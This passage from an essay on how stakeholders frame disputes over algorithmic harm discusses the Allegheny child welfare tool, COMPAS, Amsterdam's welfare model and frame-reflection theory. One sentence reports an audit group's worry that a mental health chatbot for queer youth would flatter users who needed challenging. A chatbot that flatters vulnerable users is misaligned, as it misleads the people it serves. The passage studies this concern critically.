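The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The team no longer claims to know which is more accurate. Accuracy matters here because an ethics review commissioned by the county had approved the tool largely on those grounds.

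When the county discusses racial disparity, it doesn't mention how the tool would perform alone. It could reasonably reply that it has never let the tool decide alone. But investigating high-scoring families by default gives the tool part of the decision, and the staff's willingness to override that default helps keep the disparity small.

### What call screeners made of the figures

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and showed them how the tool's recommendations for Black and white children compared with the staff's own decisions. The gap did not surprise them. Six of the screeners and three of the supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. One screener pointed out that a family with private insurance goes to private therapists, whose records the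 county doesn't have.

They worked in the same office and had seen the same figures, but they disagreed about whether fairness required them to ignore race or consider it in their own decisions. Two screeners and three supervisors said they did not look at race at all, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". But five screeners said they considered a family's race because they believed people were more willing to report Black families. One of the five was handling the case of a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The screener thought the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white.

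There was more agreement about what the tool predicts. Screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, for instance whether there was food in the fridge, and several thought the chance of removal within two years had little to do with the child's current safety. One family had the highest possible score, 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation.

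The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Five screeners and two supervisors considered this a poor sign of danger, and one of them gave the example of people who report each other in retaliation. The developers had come to a similar view and removed the prediction in 2018. On this point, the developers and staff saw the same problem and would have accepted the same solution.

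Agreement about removal may be harder to reach. The county plans to give screeners feedback on when overriding the score improves or weakens their "performance". If it measures performance by later removals, it will train staff to predict something that many of them think is irrelevant. The county is also considering showing separate scores for different outcomes, which might address their objection if one of those outcomes were closer to immediate safety.

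### A gap that depends on how the scores are combined

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) traces part of the racial gap to designers' decisions that might look purely technical. In its example, a family has three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report to the county concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the screener sees a high-risk family because of the oldest child's score.

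About 15% of children in the designers' test data scored 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of having at least one child who scored that high (1 − 0.85³). The real chance is lower because siblings share much of their family history, but combining the scores still gives larger families higher scores.

The ACLU team found that Black and non-Black families had similar shares at most levels of children's individual scores. Under the county's rule for whole households, 33% of Black households were high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size doesn't explain the whole gap, since Black households also had higher scores than other households with the same number of children.

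The team then retrained the model without some of the records it considered unfair. In the data, 27% of Black households and 9% of others included someone with a juvenile probation record. The designers had judged the model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than one who was not. Leaving out juvenile probation lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, which means the model would put about two fewer pairs of children in the right order out of every 1,000. The ACLU team concludes that including these records was a policy choice, because the model was almost as accurate without them.

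That argument is convincing, but removing contested records would not have narrowed the racial gap much either. The team also tried leaving out every indicator of whether someone had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. Among referrals with five or more children, this reduced the gap in recommended investigations from 17.4 to 15.6 points. Changing how the tool combines scores might narrow the gap more. But the county already had a policy of assessing every child in a report before it had the tool, and a screener who saw only the youngest child's score might miss a sibling in danger.

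Unlike the call screeners, the ACLU team was more concerned with who had decided how the score worked than with how staff used it. It wanted the public to be able to debate these design choices as policies. The team asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county left the analysis out of its 2024 review of the research. The team had studied a version of the tool that the county had already replaced, but believed several of the same design choices were still in use.

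### Parents and workers who mostly agreed

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use such models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents with experience of the system, and 20 had worked for a child welfare agency or studied child social work; some were both. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so their answers are weak evidence of what families in Allegheny think. The researchers showed them diagrams of how predictive models generally work, but no audit results.

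Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. Twenty-six did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Parents and workers made many of the same complaints. They thought agencies punished families instead of supporting them and that risk scores would bring more families under investigation.

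One participant, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care, argued that if a family has had six open cases, the agency has failed to help it six times. "It's measuring the system," this participant said. A more accurate model wouldn't answer this objection, because the designers would still be treating those six cases as information about the family.

The disagreements did not divide parents from staff. In one workshop, all four participants were child welfare workers who thought abolishing the system would be best. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to keep a much smaller version of it. One parent wanted to reform the agencies and abolish the models, while two of the workers wanted to abolish the agencies and keep the models. A licensing official thought models with the right data could reduce bias "in the meantime", before larger reforms took effect.

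The county considered many of the participants' concerns unjustified and wrote of a gap between "perception and reality". It objected that nobody had shown the participants the evidence that such tools reduce racial disparities, and that some of their comments were about child welfare in general. Both objections are fair, but evidence about disparities addresses only one of the complaints. A parent who thinks investigations harm families has little reason to be reassured by more similar investigation rates for Black and white families.

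The sample may also have favoured critics. The researchers found 13 people through an organisation for affected parents and most of the others through existing contacts in child welfare and schools of social work. Even if the sample had been random, 19 out of 32 would be consistent with a share of about 42% to 75% in the wider group. Stapleton and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agencies should not use these models at all, which goes further than some of their participants did.

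*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), however, cites work in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses of algorithms. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference in findings, since someone can prefer one version of a tool to another and still want neither. Who is asking may also matter. One workshop participant suspected that the models' inventors were behind the study and were collecting objections to prepare replies, although the researchers had said they were independent of any agency.

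### People who belong to more than one group

A participant who had been both a caseworker and the subject of an investigation belongs to both groups in a comparison between deployers and affected people. Researchers can also be hard to assign to one group. Chouldechova, whose equation helps explain the COMPAS dispute, wrote a 2018 study of the Allegheny tool with Vaithianathan, its lead designer. She also helped run the workshops and argued against such models.

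Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) made the overlap between these groups part of their method in *Queering the Audits*. They asked 16 queer people at an AI conference to audit four hypothetical systems. All had technical or policy backgrounds in AI, though none had worked professionally with the systems in question. One group examined a mental health chatbot for queer youth, and another examined a free chatbot that used people's disclosures to target advertising. A third considered software that removes sexually explicit images, and a fourth considered the work of people who label hateful content to train moderation software.

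All four groups traced harms mainly to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The group that studied image removal, for example, asked who had decided what counted as "sexually explicit". They expected the software to remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people if that definition treated their bodies as indecent. Measuring how consistently the software applied the definition would not reveal this fault. The ACLU team had also looked for the cause of unequal results in decisions developers made before anyone used the tool.

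The agreement among the groups is weaker evidence than it seems. The groups had 30 minutes to fill in worksheets covering each stage of development, with prompts such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have steered the groups towards similar answers. The researchers also had no conventional audit of the same systems to compare with, so they can't show that the participants found anything such an audit would have missed. People who build models for a living may also be more likely than other queer people to think of training data as a cause.

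Some participants saw both sides of a question. The group that examined the mental health chatbot worried that it would replace professional care and flatter users who needed someone to challenge them. But the group also recognised that access to the chatbot might outweigh those harms for a young person with no safe way to see a therapist.

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors miss differences within a demographic group when they define harm for the group as a whole. Two people of the same ethnicity may read the same chatbot reply differently. Someone may also enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture at first but later find them stereotyped. If half of a group finds a reply helpful and the other half finds it insulting, an average rating matches neither view. This is a position paper without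 new data, and Cha sets aside slurs and open abuse, which most people would agree are harmful.

### One audit and three groups

None of these studies gave the same audit report to developers, regulators and affected people and compared their diagnoses. The Allegheny call screeners saw figures on race, the workshop participants saw diagrams, and the queer participants read about invented systems. Groves and colleagues interviewed a different group, auditors in New York, about a different subject. Some of the apparent differences between groups may therefore come from what the researchers showed and asked them.

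Regulators are almost absent from this evidence. Allegheny County has public authority over families, but it can't be treated as an outside regulator because it is defending its own tool. NCCPR's *The machine has labeled you as high-risk* (2023), a blog post by a campaign group that opposes the tool, said the US Department of Justice was asking questions about the tool. That is too little to show how federal officials understood the problem.

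The results so far suggest that a person's role poorly predicts what they think the problem is. Call screeners disagreed with one another about race, and workers in the workshops often agreed with parents. Trust in the agency may matter more than role, but almost everyone in the workshops distrusted it, so the survey can't show how people who trust it would have answered.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to show the table of investigation rates to designers, regulators, call screeners and parents from Allegheny, and ask each of them what problem, if any, they see in it. Researchers could also give a random half of each group the county's evidence that the tool narrowed the racial gap. If the county is right that many objections rest on a misunderstanding, the people who saw that evidence should object much less than the others.

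## When is there no shared problem to disagree about?

Showing the Allegheny investigation rates to designers, regulators, call screeners and parents would reveal how they see the problem only if they understood the question in the same way and answered honestly. The researchers would also have to find the parents and persuade them to take part. Schön and Rein's theory depends on similar conditions. It explains how people can see different problems in the same situation, so it is less useful where two sides use a word in different senses, where a lawyer wrote one side's answer, or where the people harmed have never heard of the system. Some critics also doubt that the parties share any problem that exists apart from their frames.

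### Banning the word "bias"

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. People argue about whether the man has gone round the squirrel, although they agree about where both were at every moment. He has if going round means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel turns as he moves.

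Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means, and partly verbal when they also disagree about something else. His test is to ban the word and ask the parties to state a disagreement without it. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which roughly means that reasonable people who settled it would also settle the original question. If the parties can't find such a disagreement, the dispute was probably verbal.

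ProPublica said COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe denied it. If they stopped using "biased", "unfair" and similar words, they would agree that the error rates differed by race and that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. They would still disagree about whether a court choosing a risk tool should care about the error rates. Unlike the squirrel dispute, then, this one was only partly verbal. The rest is about what courts owe defendants who would not have reoffended.

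The same test can expose a false agreement. Chalmers notes that people sometimes seem to agree only because they mean different things by the same word. The Home Office has promised British police a face search algorithm "without bias", and hardly anyone would object to that. Without the word "bias", the promise might be that searches for Black and white people will produce false matches equally often at whatever threshold the police use. That is more specific than anything the Home Office has announced, and some campaigners would still not be satisfied. To find out whether people share a problem, it is therefore important to describe, without the disputed word, the change they would accept.

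Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to imply that people should stop having it, which makes the label attractive to a company that wants its critics to stop. But some arguments about words have serious consequences. Chalmers gives the examples of "murder" and "marriage", where much in law depends on whether the word applies. The word "report" matters in the same way in the job applicants' suit against Eightfold.

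Separating the senses of a word doesn't always end the argument either. American employment lawyers already distinguish unequal treatment ("disparate treatment") from unequal results ("disparate impact"), but the dispute over the June 2026 federal memo continues.

The test can also fail when the banned word is very basic. Chalmers points out that if a language had only one moral word, banning it could leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people on the basis of a score may have no simpler way to say so, and that doesn't make the objection empty.

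Schön and Rein could accept nearly all of this, since they would expect arguments about names. If Schön's two planners could not say "blight" or "community", they would still disagree about whether to knock the neighbourhood down. Banning a word removes the misunderstandings it causes, which should make any conflict between frames easier to see.

### Measured impacts and the harms behind them

People can agree on how to calculate a figure and still disagree about the harm it is supposed to represent. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that organisations construct the "impacts" in an impact assessment as stand-ins for harms, so that they have something to measure and act on. For example, an environmental assessment estimates how much a project will pollute a river, but doesn't measure the illnesses of people who drink from the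 river or the loss to people who used to swim in it.

Metcalf and colleagues' most striking example is Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar, which a consulting firm carried out in 2018. The consultants followed the standard method and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. By their account, the consultants did not mention that about 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, a refugee crisis that critics accused Facebook of helping to cause. Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military partly because of the assessment, so an assessment that misses the main harm can still lead to useful action.

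The choice of stand-in often reflects someone's interests. Metcalf and colleagues note that American research on algorithmic fairness has focused on the groups protected by Title VII, partly because companies want to limit their liability and agencies want to show that they comply. New York's hiring law has the same emphasis and requires no figures on age or disability.

British police face searches show how a count of errors can differ from the harm people suffer. The National Physical Laboratory counted searches that returned the wrong person, but such a match does that person little harm if an operator rejects it. Suppose one force gets 1,000 false matches a year and its checks stop all but two from leading to an arrest, while another force gets 300 and ten lead to arrests. The first force has more than three times as many errors by the laboratory's measure, but the second makes five times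 as many wrongful arrests. A Home Office official and a man who was wrongly arrested could both say they wanted fewer errors, with the official meaning false matches and the man meaning wrongful arrests.

A more thorough assessment also cannot easily show whether the first one measured the right harms. Judging whether an assessment was complete requires a list of the harms it should have found, and that list usually comes from another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when engineers, regulators and affected people agree that the list is good enough and somebody has the authority to order changes.

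Their paper also contains the best reply on Schön and Rein's behalf. A wildlife biologist and a soil scientist mean different things by "environmental impact", but the term is loose enough for them to work on the same assessment. Similarly, people with different frames can work together on a shared measure, as long as they can replace it when it no longer tracks the harm. The developers in Allegheny County did this when they dropped the prediction of repeat reports, which call screeners also distrusted.

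### Do policies create their own problems?

The argument about impacts assumes that there is a harm the figures could leave out. Carol Bacchi, a political theorist at the University of Adelaide, questions whether a problem exists before a policy defines it. In *The Turn to Problematization*, Bacchi (2015) criticizes theorists in the interpretive tradition for talking about problems as if they exist before anyone defines them. She places Schön's idea of "problem setting" in that tradition.

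Bacchi states her position this way: "There are no 'problems' per se. There are only problem representations." Her method starts with a proposal and works backwards to what it assumes needs to change. If a government offers women training so that more of them reach senior jobs, it represents the problem as women's lack of training. That leaves out employers who pass over well-trained women. In *Governing AI*, Bacchi discusses a study by Pham and Davies (2024) that applied this method to the European Union's AI Act. They found that the European Commission's documents present AI as necessary for productivity and some AI as a threat to citizens' rights. Sorting systems by risk makes the two ideas fit together. Pham and Davies also asked whether policies written to protect "citizens" covered migrants.

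The design of Amsterdam's Smart Check implies that the problem is errors in some welfare applications and unfair choices by staff about which ones to investigate. Hans de Zwart's alternative, an algorithm to find people missing out on benefits, would make the problem unclaimed money. Anke van der Vliet's concern about the cost of living would make it poverty, and the city would need no model. The same person could have left an address off a form, failed to claim a supplement and fallen behind with the rent. Nothing about that person determines which of these is the real problem, and the city's tests for bias, however careful, only addressed the problem Smart Check was designed for.

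A proposed change already implies a view of what is wrong, which is a serious difficulty for the idea of a shared problem. But Bacchi herself accepts that "troubling conditions may exist" and objects only to treating them as problems with a fixed meaning. An applicant whose money stops during an investigation can't buy food, whatever policy the city is discussing. Schön and Rein's argument requires only a shared situation like this, not a neutral description of the problem.

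Bacchi also wants people to change policies to reduce their harmful effects. That requires judging some effects to be harmful, and it is hard to see how the policy in question could produce every such judgement. She would probably reply that people should question those judgements too, since she asks researchers to examine their own proposals as critically as anyone else's. This comes close to frame reflection, but she distrusts consensus and doesn't want the questioning to end in a shared definition. Such open-ended questioning may suit a scholar, but it is harder for a caseworker who has to decide this week whether to pay someone.

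A different worry is that the parties think so differently that they have nothing in common to discuss. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that this idea makes no sense. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he took different schemes to be languages that nobody could translate into one another. He argued that a total failure of translation is hard even to imagine, and that no one could be in a position to judge that others' beliefs were radically different from their own.

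Suppose a welfare official has to learn a claimant's language from scratch. To work out which word means "rent", the official has to assume that the claimant is right about most ordinary things, such as living in a flat and owing money to a landlord. If the official assumed that the claimant was wrong about nearly everything, the word could just as well mean "rain". So the official can discover that the claimant has an unusual belief about rent only after crediting the claimant with many ordinary ones.

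In Amsterdam, Paul de Koning and the Participation Council disagreed deeply about whether the city should look for suspicious applications. They could disagree about this only because they both knew what an application was, who read it and what an investigation could do to someone's life. Davidson's argument therefore supports Schön and Rein's assumption that people with conflicting frames are talking about the same situation. But it doesn't show that they share a problem, because two people can agree on thousands of facts about a welfare office and still find no change that both would accept as a solution.

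### Sincere and strategic diagnoses

People who understand each other may still not say what they think. Braun describes a line of research that treats frames as resources that people deliberately choose to advance their cause. A company that expects to be sued has good reason to describe a harm as a technical fault and to say little about who approved the product. If it privately agrees with its critics, it has no conflicting frame to examine, and asking it to reflect would be naive.

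Vague laws make this easier. Metcalf and colleagues cite work by the legal scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh on how organisations decide for themselves what a law means. Most of the New York employers that replied to researchers said the hiring law did not apply to them. Some may have honestly concluded that they didn't rely on a score heavily enough for the law to cover them, and others may have found that conclusion convenient, but their replies would have been the same.

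For this reason a public statement is poor evidence of sincerity. Better evidence is something that one kind of speaker, sincere or strategic, is much more likely to produce than the other. Suppose a software vendor blames its unequal results on differences between applicants, and is equally likely to believe this or merely to find it useful. Suppose also that investigators with full access would find an internal email blaming the software at 40% of insincere companies and 5% of sincere ones, where one manager might disagree with the rest. Finding such an email would raise the chance that the vendor is insincere from 50% to 89%. Finding none would lower it only to 39%, because most insincere companies would have no such email either.

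Private documents can also show that a party meant what it said. The British police chiefs did not write their papers for the public, so their complaints about lost leads suggest that the forces really valued those leads. The plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025 allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings. If they produce those warnings in court, they will have evidence of what the company knew before the release, but the warnings wouldn't prove that its later explanation, that safeguards weaken in long conversations, was insincere.

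Outsiders rarely see both the private and public versions of a diagnosis, but they can watch whether it changes when its holder has more to gain or lose. If it changes the week a lawsuit arrives, with no new facts, it is probably strategic. A diagnosis that goes against its holder's interests is more likely to be sincere. Rutger Groot Wassink, for instance, gave bias as his reason for stopping a project on which Amsterdam had spent about half a million euros, although stopping may also have been the safer choice for a politician.

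Schön and Rein had two answers to the charge that frames are only tactics. One is that people work out their interests from their frames, which is hard to test. The other, as Braun reports, is that officials and other practitioners can reason together as well as manoeuvre against each other. Even an insincere frame can come to constrain a company, because staff, customers and courts can hold it to the safety it keeps promising. California's attorney general is now using OpenAI's safety promises against it. But if a company already sees the harm as its critics do and hides this to avoid paying, a larger fine or a duty to disclose will probably do more than discussing frames.

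### People who never enter the dispute

Many of the people with the most at stake, such as job applicants who never learn that software scored them, don't know there is a dispute. Their silence doesn't show whether they see a problem or how they see it.

Some people know what happened to them but lack words that anyone else will recognise. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses such a case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could say only that she had left for personal reasons, and her claim failed. The term "sexual harassment" did not exist until a group of women who met to talk about such experiences came up with it. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, the disadvantage people face when the shared vocabulary lacks words for their experience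 because people like them had little part in shaping it.

Something similar can happen to a parent in Allegheny County whose family has a high score because it has used public services for years. If the records were all accurate, a procedure for correcting them would not help. The parent objects that asking for help now counts as a sign of danger, and there may be no form for making that complaint. One participant in the workshops on child welfare models did raise a similar objection, but that person ran a private agency and was used to talking to officials.

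An issue can also stay off the agenda even when people have the words for it. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power both by winning decisions and by limiting public discussion to questions that are harmless to them. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an established policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent there, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. Anyone who read only the minutes would conclude that the policy was uncontroversial.

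Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, looked for omissions in 22 documents about public systems in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. Allegheny County said that community engagement was a priority and that it held six meetings about its risk tool. An evaluation of the process lists those consulted as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that the families whose data feed the tool took part. When someone at the meetings asked whether the tool would collect new data, presenters said it used only what the county already had. None of the official documents records anyone considering whether poverty should count as a sign of risk.

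Pandey and Saxena attribute this to the "legibility trap". Institutions record participation they can count, such as attendance and comments on the design, and lose the participation that would restrict them most, such as a demand not to use the system. This can happen without bad faith. But documents show what officials wrote down, which may differ from what people said. The advocacy groups may have spoken for families, and a parent may have raised poverty at a meeting and been left out of the notes. The theory is also rather hard to refute, since Oakland gave residents much stronger rights and Pandey and Saxena treat the difficulties that followed as the trap moving to a new place.

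An audit doesn't involve the people who were left out, even if it examines exactly what they care about. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) makes this point, arguing that accountability needs defined relationships between the people who build systems and the people who live with them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that AI rules rarely link what communities say to changes in a system, and proposes a ledger to record those links. A ledger would help most if it also included entries such as "asked us not to build this", with the reason officials gave for going ahead.

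Schön and Rein's best defence is that excluded people have sometimes changed the dominant frame. Braun cites the environmental justice movement in the United States as an example of a frame that gained ground because people outside the institutions fought for it. The term "sexual harassment" has a similar history. In both cases, though, the change began when people with a common grievance organised, which is difficult for job applicants who don't know they have one. Officials who reflect on their own frame may notice that somebody is missing, but they can't work out by reflection what that person would have said.

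### People who refuse to take part

Some people know about a system and can explain what is wrong with it, but decline an invitation to discuss it. They reason that discussing how to score people assumes that scoring them is acceptable. Pandey and Saxena warn that if they take part, an institution can truthfully say that it consulted the community, and the consultation can be mistaken for consent. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had helped the city choose between two measures of wrongful investigation, officials could have said that claimants' own representatives had shaped the model. The Council was willing to talk, but it rejected the project.

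Taking part in order to say no has its own risks. The activist Tawana Petty has described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. In September 2020 she told Detroit's city council that police were using facial recognition on Black residents although the technology was racially biased and mostly white cities were banning it. The council approved the contract. Council member James Tate explained that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this reduced an objection to racial surveillance to one preference among others. That seems a little unfair to Tate, since victims do have a strong interest that a council has to weigh. But his explanation doesn't answer Petty's question about why a mostly Black city should accept what other cities were rejecting.

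Oakland's city council can approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Residents who want no system at all are therefore arguing for an outcome that the procedure allows. But the procedure depends on people having the time and information to use it. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give it documents.

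People who want much the same thing can disagree about whether to join a debate on its existing terms. Braun recounts research by Jutta Joachim on the women's organisations that prepared for the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. The radicals did not want to express their demands in the language of population policy, because that would imply that poverty and environmental damage came from too many births in poor countries. The pragmatists saw a chance to get women's health and reproductive rights onto the agenda. They eventually divided the work, with the pragmatists negotiating inside and the radicals applying pressure from outside. The conference adopted a programme that gave reproductive rights a prominent place. Liberal feminists considered this a great achievement, while radical critics thought governments had used the feminist cause to serve population control.

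The Cairo case suggests that refusal and negotiation can support each other, which partly supports Schön and Rein's approach. People who refuse also have frames, and those who keep negotiating can examine them. But frame reflection requires the parties to have some reason to act together, and people who refuse deny that they have one. Officials who make it clear at the start that they might not use the system could give critics such a reason. If the contract is already signed, critics have good reason to think that their role is to make the system look acceptable.

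### When a settlement favours the stronger side

Braun asks whether an agreement is necessarily good, even when everyone takes part in reaching it. It may win over the people pressing for change while leaving unequal power as it was. She cites Herrmann (2010), who suggested that reframing and conflict resolution can themselves be part of how established power operates, producing small adjustments where critics wanted large ones. If the Participation Council had approved the model once Amsterdam removed age from it, the dispute would have ended, and the city would have had the same power to investigate claimants, with less opposition.

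Continued conflict can also favour the stronger side, because existing arrangements stay in force while it lasts. After Smart Check ended, claimants in Amsterdam still faced caseworkers with biases of their own. A defendant in jail gains little from a principled stalemate over risk scores. Braun and Herrmann show that a settlement may entrench inequality, but not that settlements usually do. One way to tell whether a settlement has done so is to ask what the weaker side can do afterwards that it couldn't do before. Claimants who gain the right to see and challenge their scores have more power, while an invitation to another meeting may change little. Braun is right that Schön and Rein focus more on showing that people can reason together than on examining who has power over whom.

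### Telling the disputes apart

Most disputes over AI harm involve more than one kind of disagreement. It makes sense to look for a conflict of frames last, because it is the hardest kind to establish and the easiest to assume. It takes only a few minutes to ban a disputed word and see whether the disagreement remains, and a missing figure can often be collected.

| Kind of dispute | Sign | Example |
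|---|---|---|
| Verbal dispute | The disagreement disappears when the parties stop using a particular word | Whether the man went round the squirrel |
| Factual dispute | The parties can name a result that would settle the matter for all of them | Whether most of the leads that British police lost pointed to the wrong people |
| Conflict of interest | The parties see the problem alike in private, or a diagnosis changes when the stakes change and the facts don't | New York employers that paid for an audit and hid a bad result |
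| Exclusion | People who bear the errors are in the data but not in the discussion | Job applicants who never learn that software scored them |
| Refusal | People understand the proposal and won't help to improve it, because helping would imply that it is acceptable | The radical critics of population policy before the Cairo conference |
| Frame conflict | The disagreement survives clear words and agreed facts, interests don't explain it, and the parties would not accept the same change as a solution | De Koning and the Participation Council on whether Amsterdam should look for suspicious applications |

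## Can frame reflection settle disputes over AI harm?

Paul de Koning and Amsterdam's Participation Council disagreed about whether the city should look for suspicious welfare applications at all. Schön and Rein proposed frame reflection for conflicts of this kind. City staff met the Council three times without persuading it. Those meetings were a poor test of frame reflection, because the city had already been designing its model for about two years.

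Frame reflection requires the parties to have a reason to act together and some willingness to question their own views, and either may be missing. They also need enough trust to admit a gap in their thinking without expecting the admission to be used against them in court. The process often takes years, and the decision must still be open, since otherwise one side is only explaining a decision already made.

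Agreement is a poor test of success, because a tired or outnumbered party may agree to almost anything. Better tests are whether anyone's decision changed and whether fewer people came to harm. It would be a smaller success if each side could describe the other's objection in words the other would accept.

### What changed in environmental disputes

Disputes over pollution and land offer some evidence of what reflection can achieve. *Making Sense of Intractable Environmental Conflicts* (Lewicki, Gray and Elliott, 2003) collects studies of such disputes, including fights over toxic waste and over growth in Colorado, and compares how the parties framed them. *Frame Changes and the Management of Intractable Conflicts* (Shmueli, Elliott and Kaufman, 2006) draws on this work and describes what happened in Alton Park, a mostly African American neighbourhood of Chattanooga, Tennessee, next to land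 that heavy industry had contaminated.

Residents blocked the clean-up of a badly polluted stream for more than a year. The plan was to store tons of tar-based waste temporarily at the plant that had produced it, and residents feared the waste would never leave. They accepted the project after forming an advisory panel that went through the procedures in detail. Because the panel let them check the risk they feared, nobody had to persuade them first that the fear was unreasonable.

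After decades of litigation and open conflict, residents began a ten-year dialogue with a chemical manufacturer. The two sides never agreed about what counted as a risk, yet the plant became safer and the neighbourhood gained other benefits. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that reducing the risk "did not require a shared frame of what constituted risk". This is encouraging for reducing harm, but a little awkward for Schön and Rein's case for frame reflection, since the frames that mattered most to the dispute did not change.

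The parties' views of each other can change more easily than their sense of identity. Shmueli and colleagues advise mediators to leave identity alone and work on how people see their opponents. When the US Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary clean-air project in two Cleveland neighbourhoods in 2000, residents regarded all businesses as polluters. They came to see the business representatives as partners only after six months of working together.

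Technical reassurance can fail to address what people object to. Israeli officials were certain that the advanced technology planned for a national landfill at Dudaim, in the southern Negev region, posed no environmental risk. Local people replied that they were not the nation's garbage dump. They already accepted the known risks of large petrochemical plants and an army camp nearby, so a safer landfill would probably not have satisfied them. Residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood might respond similarly to the promise of a more accurate face search.

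None of these cases can show that reflection caused the improvements. Chattanooga was rebuilding its economy and consulting residents across the city at the same time, and the threat of more lawsuits may have influenced the chemical company. Shmueli and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether particular interventions change frames, or whether changing them alters the course of a dispute.

A dispute in Minnesota allows a closer comparison because people tried two methods of resolving it. Riders of all-terrain vehicles (ATVs), environmental groups and the state's natural resources department had argued for years over the use of public forests. In 2002 the legislature ordered the department to set up a 22-member task force, which could recommend only what every member accepted. The members could not agree on any recommendation about protecting the forests from ATVs, although that concern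 was a major reason for creating the task force. One member recalled that the chairs and others had scolded people who held out. The legislature adopted none of the recommendations the task force did make.

In *Diagnostic reframing of intractable environmental problems* (2012), Asah, Bengston and colleagues then asked people from 17 groups to sort 60 cards, most of them with statements the parties had made. Each person could sort the cards alone, from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Only three cards could go at each end, so people had to weigh their opponents' points against their own. The researchers analysed 96 of these sorts and found three common views of the problem. In the table, positive scores mean agreement and zero is neutral.

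| Statement, shortened | View 1: the state fails to protect the forests | View 2: ATV riding does the damage | View 3: a few bad riders and unclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders do not pay the true cost of their sport | 1.67 | 1.66 | −1.60 |
| The department is committed to protecting the forests | −1.37 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Motorised recreation has no place in public forests | −0.54 | −1.76 | −2.11 |
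| Quiet uses do not justify the land reserved for them | −0.78 | −1.27 | −0.28 |

The first two rows contain real disagreements. The last two suggest that each side had misjudged the other, and finding this out did not require them to meet. Riders had thought their opponents simply wanted ATVs out of the forests, and people who wanted quiet had thought riders resented their use of the land.

The scores are averages, though, and only four of the 42 people who shared the first view were environmental advocates, so some advocates may still have wanted a ban. The researchers also removed hostile language from the cards, which may have removed part of the dispute. Asah and colleagues point out that people who agree on the problem may still disagree on the remedy, so the exercise is evidence that understanding improved but doesn't show that the dispute was settled.

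Amsterdam could have run something similar at little cost. Cards with statements from claimants, caseworkers and the model's designers might have shown whether Council members objected mainly to software scoring people or to the officials who would use the scores. The city could have addressed some of the objections to the officials without giving up the software.

### Choosing the questions together

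When parties to a technical dispute hire their own experts, each tends to use the data that suit it and dismiss the rest. MIT's *Joint Fact-Finding* explains that this is easy because almost any technical question allows more than one reasonable approach. In joint fact-finding, the parties identify the important questions together and work out what they need to know to answer them. Alton Park's advisory panel did something similar.

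The method would suit the open question of how many leads lost at the higher threshold in British police face searches pointed to the right person. The police, the Home Office and a critic such as Liberty could agree on a sample of old searches and on what would count as a correct identification. They could also agree in advance that the higher threshold should stay if, say, more than 80% of the lost leads were wrong. These agreements would make it harder for anyone who disliked the result to change the question afterwards.

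But an answer would not settle whether police should have such a search at all. *Joint fact finding*, a guide from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), notes that the method works better for problems about facts than about values. The method also aims at consensus, and researchers without a close link to a government body have to adapt it.

A company also needs a reason to take part. CAO, the ombudsman for the World Bank Group's private-sector lending and insurance, offers joint fact-finding as an alternative to court when communities and companies disagree over projects the group supports. A company that depends on that support may see good reason to take part. A vendor of hiring software has much less reason to do so with job applicants, who are not its customers.

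### Hoppe's rules for finding the right problem

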